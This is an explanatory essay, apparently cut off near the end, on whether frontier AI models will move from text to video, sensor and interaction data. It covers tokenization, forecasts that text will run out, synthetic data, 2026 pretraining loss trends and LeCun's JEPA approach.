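# Will future frontier AI systems be trained mainly on video, sensor and interaction data instead of text?

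## What would it mean to train a frontier model mainly on non-text data?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The frontier models of 2026 learn mostly from text and computer code. Some researchers expect the most advanced systems to move to video, sensor readings, and records of what happened when a machine acted. They include Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, and Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Both work on world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to a given action. Li wrote in an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn the statistics of space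 and time, such as how light falls on a surface. Other researchers expect language to stay at the centre of training, with other data added.

The case for moving away from text rests partly on the finite stock of human text and partly on the limits of what a model can learn from it. In *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) writes that a language model can describe how to drive a car but has only encyclopaedic knowledge of gravity or friction. Whether the move is likely depends a good deal on what "mainly" means, because the same training run can be one-third video by one measure and more than 99 percent video by another.

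### How developers train a frontier model

Models are trained in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Open models are the easiest to study in detail because their developers publish their training methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the largest with about 380 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output).

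The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which has 250,624 entries in the larger K2-Horizon models. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of that material was synthetic, meaning other models had generated it.

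Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts data it has not seen. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: 0.69 if that probability was one in two, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses the information in text. (A loss on text therefore gives no direct reading of how well a model predicts video.)

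Next comes mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on more carefully selected data. K2-Horizon's largest model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and transcripts of agents, which are models that act through software tools. Frontier models now generally go through this stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia. Because pretraining data contain almost no examples of agents at work, the researchers mix a small share of agent records with code repositories, change histories and build logs.

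Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and the training algorithm makes the ones that earned reward more likely. The K2 Team placed its largest model in environments such as a search engine, a sandboxed computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a program called a verifier scored each outcome.

This late stage can change a model a great deal even when pretraining loss barely changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The evaluation set-ups differed somewhat, so the three-point gap between 3.5 and 3.6 may mean little. The pattern is stronger in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had the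 better pretraining loss and scored 137, while o3, a model built around reinforcement learning, scored 149. An account of what a model learned from therefore has to cover later training as well as pretraining.

### How a video frame becomes tokens

Developers turn video into tokens by dividing the picture into small pieces. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, describes several methods. The simplest divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each patch has 196 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. A small network turns those 588 numbers into a list of the same length as the lists that represent text tokens inside the model, so the model can process patches and word pieces in one sequence. The researchers' default method adds a separate,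 pretrained image encoder, so that each token carries information about what its patch shows as well as its colours. Another variant replaces the patches with codes from a fixed list, much like a text vocabulary.

A video is a series of such frames. At 30 frames a second and 256 tokens a frame, it comes to 7,680 tokens a second, or more than 27 million an hour. Most of that is repetition, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike. Developers can reduce the count by keeping only a few frames or by encoding several as one set of tokens, so the count depends on the tokenizer as well as the footage. This is also true of text, to a lesser degree. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of only 64,256 entries, so the same page becomes more tokens than it would with a larger vocabulary.

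### Video, sensor readings and interaction data

World data are recordings of the world or of actions in it, as opposed to text people wrote. They include quite different kinds of material.

Video is easier to get in bulk than sensor or interaction data. It shows how things look and move, but a camera captures only light, and internet footage rarely comes with a record of what the person or machine in it was trying to do.

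Sensors record some of what a camera misses, such as distances from a laser scanner, the angles of a robot's joints, acceleration, temperature and the force on a gripper. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave ABC News the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. Video shows the fingers closing, but only a force or touch sensor records how hard they press. Machines differ in which sensors they carry and where, so readings from different robots can't be combined as easily as text from different web pages.

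Interaction data are records of what a system did and what happened next. A model trained only on video can learn what usually comes next, but a model that is also given the actions can learn how the outcome depends on them. Chatellier does not count video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models because a user cannot try a different action and get a different future.

The actions can also take place in software. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company Cursor trained its coding model by having an agent delete a feature from a working program, then having the model rebuild it, with rewards based on the program's own tests. The resulting record consists entirely of text, such as code, commands and error messages, but no person wrote it, and it shows what an action did. Interaction data can therefore count as text or as an alternative to text, depending on whether it is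 classified by medium or by origin. Much of the disagreement over where training is heading comes from classifying records like these differently.

### Four measures of "mainly"

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20 trillion text tokens and 40 trillion video tokens. Each second of footage takes up 1 megabit, and the video tokenizer turns it into 30 tokens. Each text token takes up 4 bytes. The developer then runs reinforcement learning on text alone, using as much compute (as many arithmetic operations) as pretraining did.

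The run is invented, but most of its parts are fairly realistic. The 4-byte figure comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which uses it because 4 bytes are enough to store a token's number in the vocabulary. The heavy use of reinforcement learning has a precedent in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), which reports reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The amount of video is the least realistic part. At 30 tokens a second, 40 trillion tokens are about 370 million hours, roughly 370 times the million or so hours used to train Meta's video model V-JEPA 2.

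The following calculations assume that a video token takes as much compute as a text token, which is roughly true when both pass through the same network.

| What one counts | Text in pretraining | Video in pretraining | Reinforcement learning on text | Video's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | not counted | 67% |
| Compute, with pretraining as 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 33% |
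| Raw bytes of pretraining data | 80 terabytes | about 167,000 terabytes | not counted | over 99% |

The byte count is the least informative of these. One second of footage is 125,000 bytes and yields 30 tokens, so each video token represents more than 4,000 bytes, about a thousand times as many as a text token. Much of that is detail a model has little use for, so the higher byte count doesn't mean that a model learned a thousand times as much from video. LeCun's own designs aim to discard such detail, and Chatellier gives the movement of leaves on a tree as an example.

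The share of tokens is a better measure, but it depends on the tokenizer. If the developer had kept one 256-token frame per second, the same 370 million hours would have come to about 341 trillion tokens, and video's share would have risen from 67 to 94 percent. It also matters which tokens the model has to predict. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a common set-up in which image patches are placed among the text tokens, but the loss is computed only on the text. A model trained this way could take in twice as much video as text without ever having to predict a frame.

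Measuring by compute covers every training stage and shows where the developer spent its money. The result depends heavily on how much compute goes to reinforcement learning, which varies in practice. Pretraining took most of the compute in K2-Horizon, and in a similar run with the invented run's data mix, video would still account for more than half of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best split of a fixed budget between the two stages. For a tiny model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries, and more pretraining could raise it further. The invented run's even split therefore gives reinforcement learning a share at the high end of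 what these sources support. The non-text share also depends on whether data is classified by origin or by medium. If the reinforcement learning records count as interaction data because of their origin, the invented run is 83 percent non-text by compute, compared with 33 percent if they are classified by medium.

To learn which data the model's abilities depend on, one has to go beyond these counts and train a second model without the data in question, then compare the two. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) did this with models of 71 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion text tokens plus between zero and 75 billion tokens of image-and-text data. The added data hardly changed average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks, but models trained with it did clearly better on text-only questions about spatial relations.

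A model's skill with images may also come partly from text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and the models' scores on questions about images rose with each increase in text.

Dependence is the measure that matters most for what a model can do and how it represents the world. It is also the most expensive to measure, because a frontier model would need a second frontier-scale training run, so the evidence comes from small models. Compute is the best proxy among the quantities that can be counted directly.

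### Language-first, joint and world-data-first training

The share of each type of data doesn't show the order in which a model trains on them. The hypothetical training run could have used all the text first, all the video first, or a mix of both from the start.

Language-first training means training a model on text and then adding images, video or actions. In a recent example, *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trained a finished text model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict the next visual token of web video, without captions or any other text. After a final round of training on instructions, the model averaged 48.9 on text benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for a version not trained on video, so the video training had not reduced its text performance.

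In joint training, developers train one model from scratch on text and world data together. The models in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) learned from text, video, captioned images and video paired with actions, all in the same pretraining run.

World-data-first training starts with video, sensor or interaction data and adds language late or not at all. V-JEPA 2, the usual example, learned without language by predicting hidden parts of videos. It predicted its own learned summary of those parts instead of their pixels. Researchers could later connect it to a language model, and the combined system could answer questions about a video.

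The share of each data type, such as "two-thirds video", does not fully describe a training run, because the order of the data also affects the results. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared joint training with training in separate stages, using the same 1 trillion tokens: half language, a quarter image understanding and a quarter image generation. All six possible orders of the stages did worse on visual tasks than joint training. The models were small by frontier standards and the visual data were still images, so the result may not carry over to video at scale.

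### Ontology

The kind of training data and its order may also affect a model's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world. To understand what a model knows, people must be able to express its concepts in their own. A model trained on text had to predict sentences built from human categories such as "friction" or "debt", while a model trained only on video could classify motion in ways that no language has words for. An ontology is alien if important concepts in it have no close human counterpart, and translating the model's knowledge then becomes a separate problem.

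## Is text running out, and would a shortage force a switch?

People have published a finite amount of text, and developers of language models have trained on more of it every year. If they run out, they will need something else to train on, and video, sensor readings and interaction data are obvious candidates. But a shortage would lead to a switch only if it came soon and developers preferred these kinds of data to other remedies.

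Later writers usually quote a forecast from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that if the trends of the time continued, developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval), with 2028 as the middle estimate.

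### How Epoch AI arrived at 300 trillion tokens

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the full paper behind that summary, gives the calculation. The researchers rewrote the paper in 2024 with the newer forecast. They started with the number of pages in Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes a token, 250 billion pages of that size would hold about 440 trillion tokens. All of these inputs are uncertain, and when the researchers varied them in a simulation, the middle estimate was 510 trillion.

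| Stock of text | Middle estimate, in tokens | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion (95%) |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion (95%) |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion (95%) |
| Usable stock, after filtering and repetition | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion (90%) |

Much of the indexed text isn't useful for training. From experiments with filtered web data, the researchers concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then multiplied the remaining text because a model can learn from the same page more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion. The headline number includes this repetition, so the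 amount of distinct text is smaller, roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

To estimate demand, the researchers looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 2.4 each year gives 24 trillion for 2025, 58 trillion for 2026, 138 trillion for 2027 and 332 trillion for 2028, when demand passes supply.

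They averaged this with a second projection, based on how much compute developers could afford. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the compute and D the number of tokens, then D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the researchers expected by 2028, would need roughly 400 trillion tokens.

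Text would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more of it, which researchers call overtraining. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget, but a company with millions of users can accept slightly lower performance in return for a smaller model that costs less to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter, with compute unchanged, takes √5 or about 2.2 times as much text. That is nearly a year's growth, so the text would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and brings the date forward to 2025.

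Epoch's researchers thought overtraining by a factor of five was reasonable for models near the frontier, although Meta had overtrained its Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are now overtrained by a factor of up to 100, because reinforcement learning and everyday use both involve running the model a lot. They give no source for the number. If it holds for the largest models, then by Epoch's method text ran out in 2025, and the leading developers have already had to work around the shortage.

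The forecast has also been badly wrong before. In 2022, Epoch predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. (Fortune (2024) gave the predicted date as 2026, but Epoch's own summary gives 2024.) Epoch had assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, totalling about 10 trillion tokens. Two findings then raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, which raised it fivefold, and several passes over the same text did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The web itself had hardly grown. The date moved by four years because researchers had changed their view of which text a model could use, and it could move again for the same reason.

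### Dataset sizes since 2024

Later works tend to repeat Epoch's estimate without recalculating it. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a projection that text will run out by 2028, or by 2026 if models are heavily overtrained. 姚 (2026) still gives a range of 2026 to 2032 in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an October article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

The supply of text also varies widely between languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share held for Epoch's 510 trillion tokens, under 7 trillion would be Chinese before filtering, and perhaps 1 or 2 trillion after it. A developer that wanted to train mainly on Chinese would have run short years ago, but in practice developers train models on many languages at once.

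Published figures on recent datasets are too sparse to test the forecast well. Epoch's trend implies a dataset of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. K2-Horizon's largest model used 15.1 trillion in pretraining, about the same as Llama 3 two years earlier, and much of that text was generated by other models. Open models are usually smaller than frontier ones, though, so K2-Horizon doesn't refute the trend. OpenAI says only that it trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on a text-only dataset with "trillions of tokens". Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens, but only in passing, in an analogy about the carrying capacity of large models. Given the published sizes, leading developers could have used a small part of the stock of text or nearly all of it.

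### Ways round a shortage

Training on the same text more than once is the easiest remedy, but Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion already includes it, so developers can't count on much more from repetition. Epoch relied on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who estimated that repeated passes could make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size. Epoch cut the upper limit to 5, because each pass adds less than the one before and reaching 15 would take a very inefficient training run. Patel and Han add that dozens of passes over a small, strictly filtered collection produce a worse model than training on a larger, less filtered one.

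Another option is to build larger models and leave the data as they are. A scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data and training compute, shows how far this can go. The one Epoch used has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Adding parameters shrinks the second term. If D stays at 300 trillion, the third term never changes, so the loss levels off however large the model becomes. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a developer could still gain as much as from a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data before reaching the plateau. Such models would be expensive to run, which is the reason developers have been going the other way. A developer that currently overtrains has more room still, because it can first give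 up the overtraining.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and messaging services about as much again. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. The text is also divided among competing companies, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

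Developers could also pay people to write. The same researchers calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is far too expensive for general text but can be worthwhile in a narrow field. 姚 describes how clinical specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, working with the data company Snorkel AI, wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and tested them on 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. A program extended this small amount of very good data, and the resulting model identified a breast cancer subtype with 93 percent accuracy.

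#### Text written by models

Model-written text could in principle replace all of the missing human text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Epoch's researchers considered training on model-written text one of the most promising ways to overcome a shortage, but called the evidence mixed.

The main objection is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. They found that when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the text grows more uniform and less realistic. Sampling explains much of this. Suppose an expression occurs on average once in a million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that the expression won't appear. If it doesn't, a model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and over many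 generations the rarer parts of the language disappear. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* raises a related objection, that synthetic text lacks the linguistic diversity of human writing.

There are two good replies. The first is that developers need not throw the human text away. Several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, found that mixing human text with synthetic text reduces the damage. This makes collapse much less of a threat to a developer that keeps its old data, though it also means the human text goes on being necessary. The second is that developers can check what a model writes before training on it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic data, and a proof is either valid or it isn't. The check adds something the first model didn't have, namely which of its attempts were right. (Reinforcement learning works in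 a similar way and is another source of training data.)

A page of history or a character sketch is much harder to check than mathematics or code, so the evidence for synthetic text is good in those two fields but limited elsewhere. Developers do find it useful, as K2-Horizon shows. Patel and Han call the question of how far synthetic text can extend a fixed stock of human text crucial, but they did not test it.

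#### Getting more from the same text

Better methods can reduce the need for text. Epoch's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because models make better use of their data. If most of that improvement came from better use of data, it would offset the 2.4-fold growth in demand, but nobody knows what share did.

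Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

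Developers can't repeat part of the twelvefold gain, because it came from having more text to choose from. The 2019 collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the newer ones draw on crawls of the whole internet. The rest of the gain came from better filtering, which has limits when the stock of text is fixed. The gain may also be smaller for frontier models. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, billions of times fewer than the run Epoch expected for 2028, and Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from strict filtering because they have capacity to spare.

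#### Other kinds of data

Only the last remedy would amount to a switch, or the start of one. Epoch's researchers estimated that all the video on the web was equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, and concluded that images and video together would not provide enough data to prevent a bottleneck. Their estimate assumes 30 tokens per second of footage, and a tokenizer that used more tokens per second would raise the total in proportion. Scientific records are far larger. One forecast the researchers cite has genome sequencing alone producing between 2 and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But they said nobody had shown that such data would make a language model better at anything else.

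The researchers did expect developers to overcome the shortage somehow. Companies had been spending far more on compute than on data, and they would shift money to data if it became the scarcer of the two. The researchers named synthetic data, other kinds of data and better efficiency as the most likely solutions. Of these, only using other kinds of data involves moving away from text.

### What the loss figures of 2026 add

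If text had become a serious constraint, we might expect pretraining to have stalled, and in early 2025 many people thought it had. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use log-perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety limits. As a first step, he released OpenAI's own measurements on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right next token a 37 percent chance. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 (40 percent), and a later model at about 0.76 (47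 percent) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in the evaluation group METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The earlier average overstates progress after GPT-4, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, more than three and a half years' progress at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. People who thought pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI at the time, but wrong to expect the stall to last.

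On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' values can't be compared directly, because each depends on the test text and the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. The same problem may affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart leaves out some real progress during the flat years.

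The test set is also a weakness, because OpenAI measured all its models on a small sample from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a better score on code may reflect that emphasis rather than a generally better model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this on 19 open models, using web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one did well on the others, which suggests that testing on code instead of other text matters little. But the open models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and size alone would produce much of that agreement. The result also doesn't rule out that one company, in one year, improved on code faster than on everything else.

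Some of the acceleration may also be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, in similar terms, and March is close to the bend in METR's lines. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. One test would be to plot loss against training compute, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see, but OpenAI's chart gives only dates.

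Whatever OpenAI trained on in 2026, a lack of useful data did not stop its models from getting better at predicting code. That counts against the view that text had already run out and left developers with no way to improve their models. It does not show that plenty of human text remains, because most remedies for a shortage would produce the same improvement. OpenAI could have added synthetic text, used more code, found better methods, or trained much larger models on the same data. If gw is right about the delayed scale-up, larger models may explain much of the improvement. Neither company has said what its models learned from. Epoch's middle date of 2028 has not arrived, so its forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

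From 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, whatever the reason, but its models kept improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. The model o3, which was built around reinforcement learning, scored 22 points higher in capability than GPT-4o at roughly the same loss. The open models Ivanov studied fit the same pattern. Among those with equal loss, scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. If a shortage of text froze pretraining loss, and if those models are a fair guide, progress might continue at about half its speed. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for new data, but they would also have several years' practice at improving models without it. To be worth using, world data would have to teach models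 things that text and reinforcement learning don't.

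## What does video teach a model that text does not?

The best-known argument that video holds something text lacks is a comparison of data volume, which Yann LeCun has used in lectures for years. He argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through its eyes as a large language model takes in from text. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) put the child's waking time at 16,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second. For the language model, he assumed 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each.

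Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading nine hours a day at 250 words a minute would take 400,000 years to finish that much text. On these figures, the child has taken in as much data as the model after 12,500 waking hours, soon after its third birthday.

LeCun's inputs to this comparison have changed a good deal. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard two years earlier, LeCun (2024) concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model.

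| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's data divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |

Larger training sets explain a factor of 3 in that drop, and a different assumed number of bytes per token explains another 1.5. The remaining factor of 10 comes from a lower guess at how much data the optic nerve carries. The estimate for text is also uncertain. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on a talk LeCun gave in Paris in 2026, describes 10¹⁴ bytes as all the text on the internet. But Epoch AI's middle estimate for the indexed web, 510 trillion tokens of 4 bytes each, comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. "About as many bytes" is a fair summary of the 2026 inputs, but it could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

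### Redundancy

Raw byte counts may also be a poor measure of how much a model can learn from video and text, since most of each video frame repeats the one before it. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), the host objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision.

LeCun accepted that language is compressed, but argued that this makes it worse for learning by prediction. A model can learn by predicting missing parts of its input only where the parts depend on one another. The more they depend on one another, he argued, the more structure the model can find.

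A model needs redundancy in video to learn from it, but redundancy alone is not enough. It can learn nothing from random static, which has no redundancy, or from a film of a blank wall after the first frame, because the rest is almost entirely redundant. Useful footage lies in between. When a ball rolls across a floor, a model can predict each frame from the earlier ones, but only if it has picked out the ball and its speed.

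Text also has plenty of redundancy, since a good model can predict most of the raw bytes. GPT-4's log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code works out to 1.3 bits per token, compared with 24 bits per token in LeCun's count, though code is probably easier to predict than most prose.

LeCun's reply is a decent argument that video is learnable, but it undercuts his original comparison. If the structure a model can find is what matters, the number of bytes reaching the eye is the wrong measure. People born blind learn about objects and space without any of those bytes, through touch, hearing and movement.

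Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on about a million hours of video, more than 60 times as many as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. Hours of footage therefore don't explain the child's advantage either, though the comparison is rough because the model is small and saw short, low-resolution clips. A child also chooses where to look, picks things up and finds out what happens, and LeCun himself credits early knowledge to "observation and interaction".

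### How much video is there?

Epoch AI estimates that all the video on the web amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens. At 30 tokens a second, that is 12.5 billion hours. According to LeCun's slides, YouTube receives 16,000 hours of video every half hour. At that rate, it would need about 45 years to accumulate 12.5 billion hours, so most of the video in Epoch AI's estimate would have to be on other sites.

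The table compares three encodings of the same footage, from coarse to fine. The last column shows how much of the footage would fit in a training run of 400 trillion tokens, roughly the size that Epoch's compute projection implied for 2028.

| Encoding | Tokens per second | Whole stock, in tokens | Compared with 300 trillion text tokens | Hours covered by 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
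| Epoch's assumption | 30 | 1,350 trillion | 4.5 times | 3.7 billion |
| One 256-token frame a second | 256 | 11,500 trillion | 38 times | 430 million |
| Thirty 256-token frames a second | 7,680 | 346,000 trillion | 1,150 times | 14 million |

The rows differ only in how finely the video is encoded. A finer encoding produces more tokens from the same video, so the stock looks larger, but the compute budget covers fewer hours. The run could cover nearly a third of all web video at 30 tokens a second, but only about one hour in 900 at 7,680. A developer using fine encodings would therefore run out of compute long before it ran out of video.

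Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. Its estimate of the total for 2030 ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, partly because of uncertainty about encoding. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that training world models takes far more computing power than training language models, and that video is harder to collect and label. Running world models is also expensive. The start-up Odyssey needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each person using its Odyssey 2 model.

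### Predicting pixels

The most direct way to train a model on video is to adapt the method used for text. The developer shows the model some frames, has it predict the next one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between the prediction and the real frame. A model that predicts well ought to have learned something about how things move.

Uncertainty about what comes next is harder to represent in video than in text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word because its vocabulary has only a few hundred thousand entries. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, so no model can list them all with a probability for each.

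A model that has to commit to one frame does something worse than guess. Suppose a ball on top of a ridge will roll left or right with equal probability. Take a pixel on the left that will have brightness 1 if the ball comes that way and 0 if it doesn't. If the model predicts brightness g, its expected squared error is

½(1 − g)² + ½g²

The expected squared error is lowest at g = ½, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for predicting either 0 or 1. So the model learns to draw a faint ball on both sides, which will never happen. Real footage has this problem in many parts of the frame at once. In LeCun's usual example, a camera pans across a room. A model may predict that a wall and a couch will come into view, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet.

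Modern video generators mostly avoid the blur by using diffusion, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes briefly. Developers add noise to real images or videos and train a network to remove some of it. To generate something new, they start with noise and apply the network many times. The result is one sharp, possible future instead of an average of all of them.

These systems partly answer LeCun's objection to generative models. In 2024 he called a decade of attempts to learn by reconstructing images and video "a complete failure", and his 2026 slides still advise researchers to abandon generative models. If he means that such models can't produce coherent video, he is wrong. His narrower complaint was that a model trained to fill in every pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as carpet texture and ends up with a poor internal description of the scene.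 Sharp output doesn't settle that, because a model can render a carpet accurately and still predict poorly what will happen when someone pulls it.

### Predicting a representation

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A representation here is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image or clip. In the video version, training goes roughly like this:

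1. Take a clip and hide the same region in each of its frames.
2. Run the damaged clip and the full clip through two encoders, networks that turn each into a representation.
3. Have a third network, the predictor, work out the representation of the full clip from that of the damaged one.
4. Measure the error between the two representations, without ever drawing the missing pixels, and adjust the networks to reduce it.

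Because the encoder learns together with the predictor, it can lower the error by leaving out whatever the predictor can't predict. LeCun and Manyika compare this to the gas law, which gives pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule.

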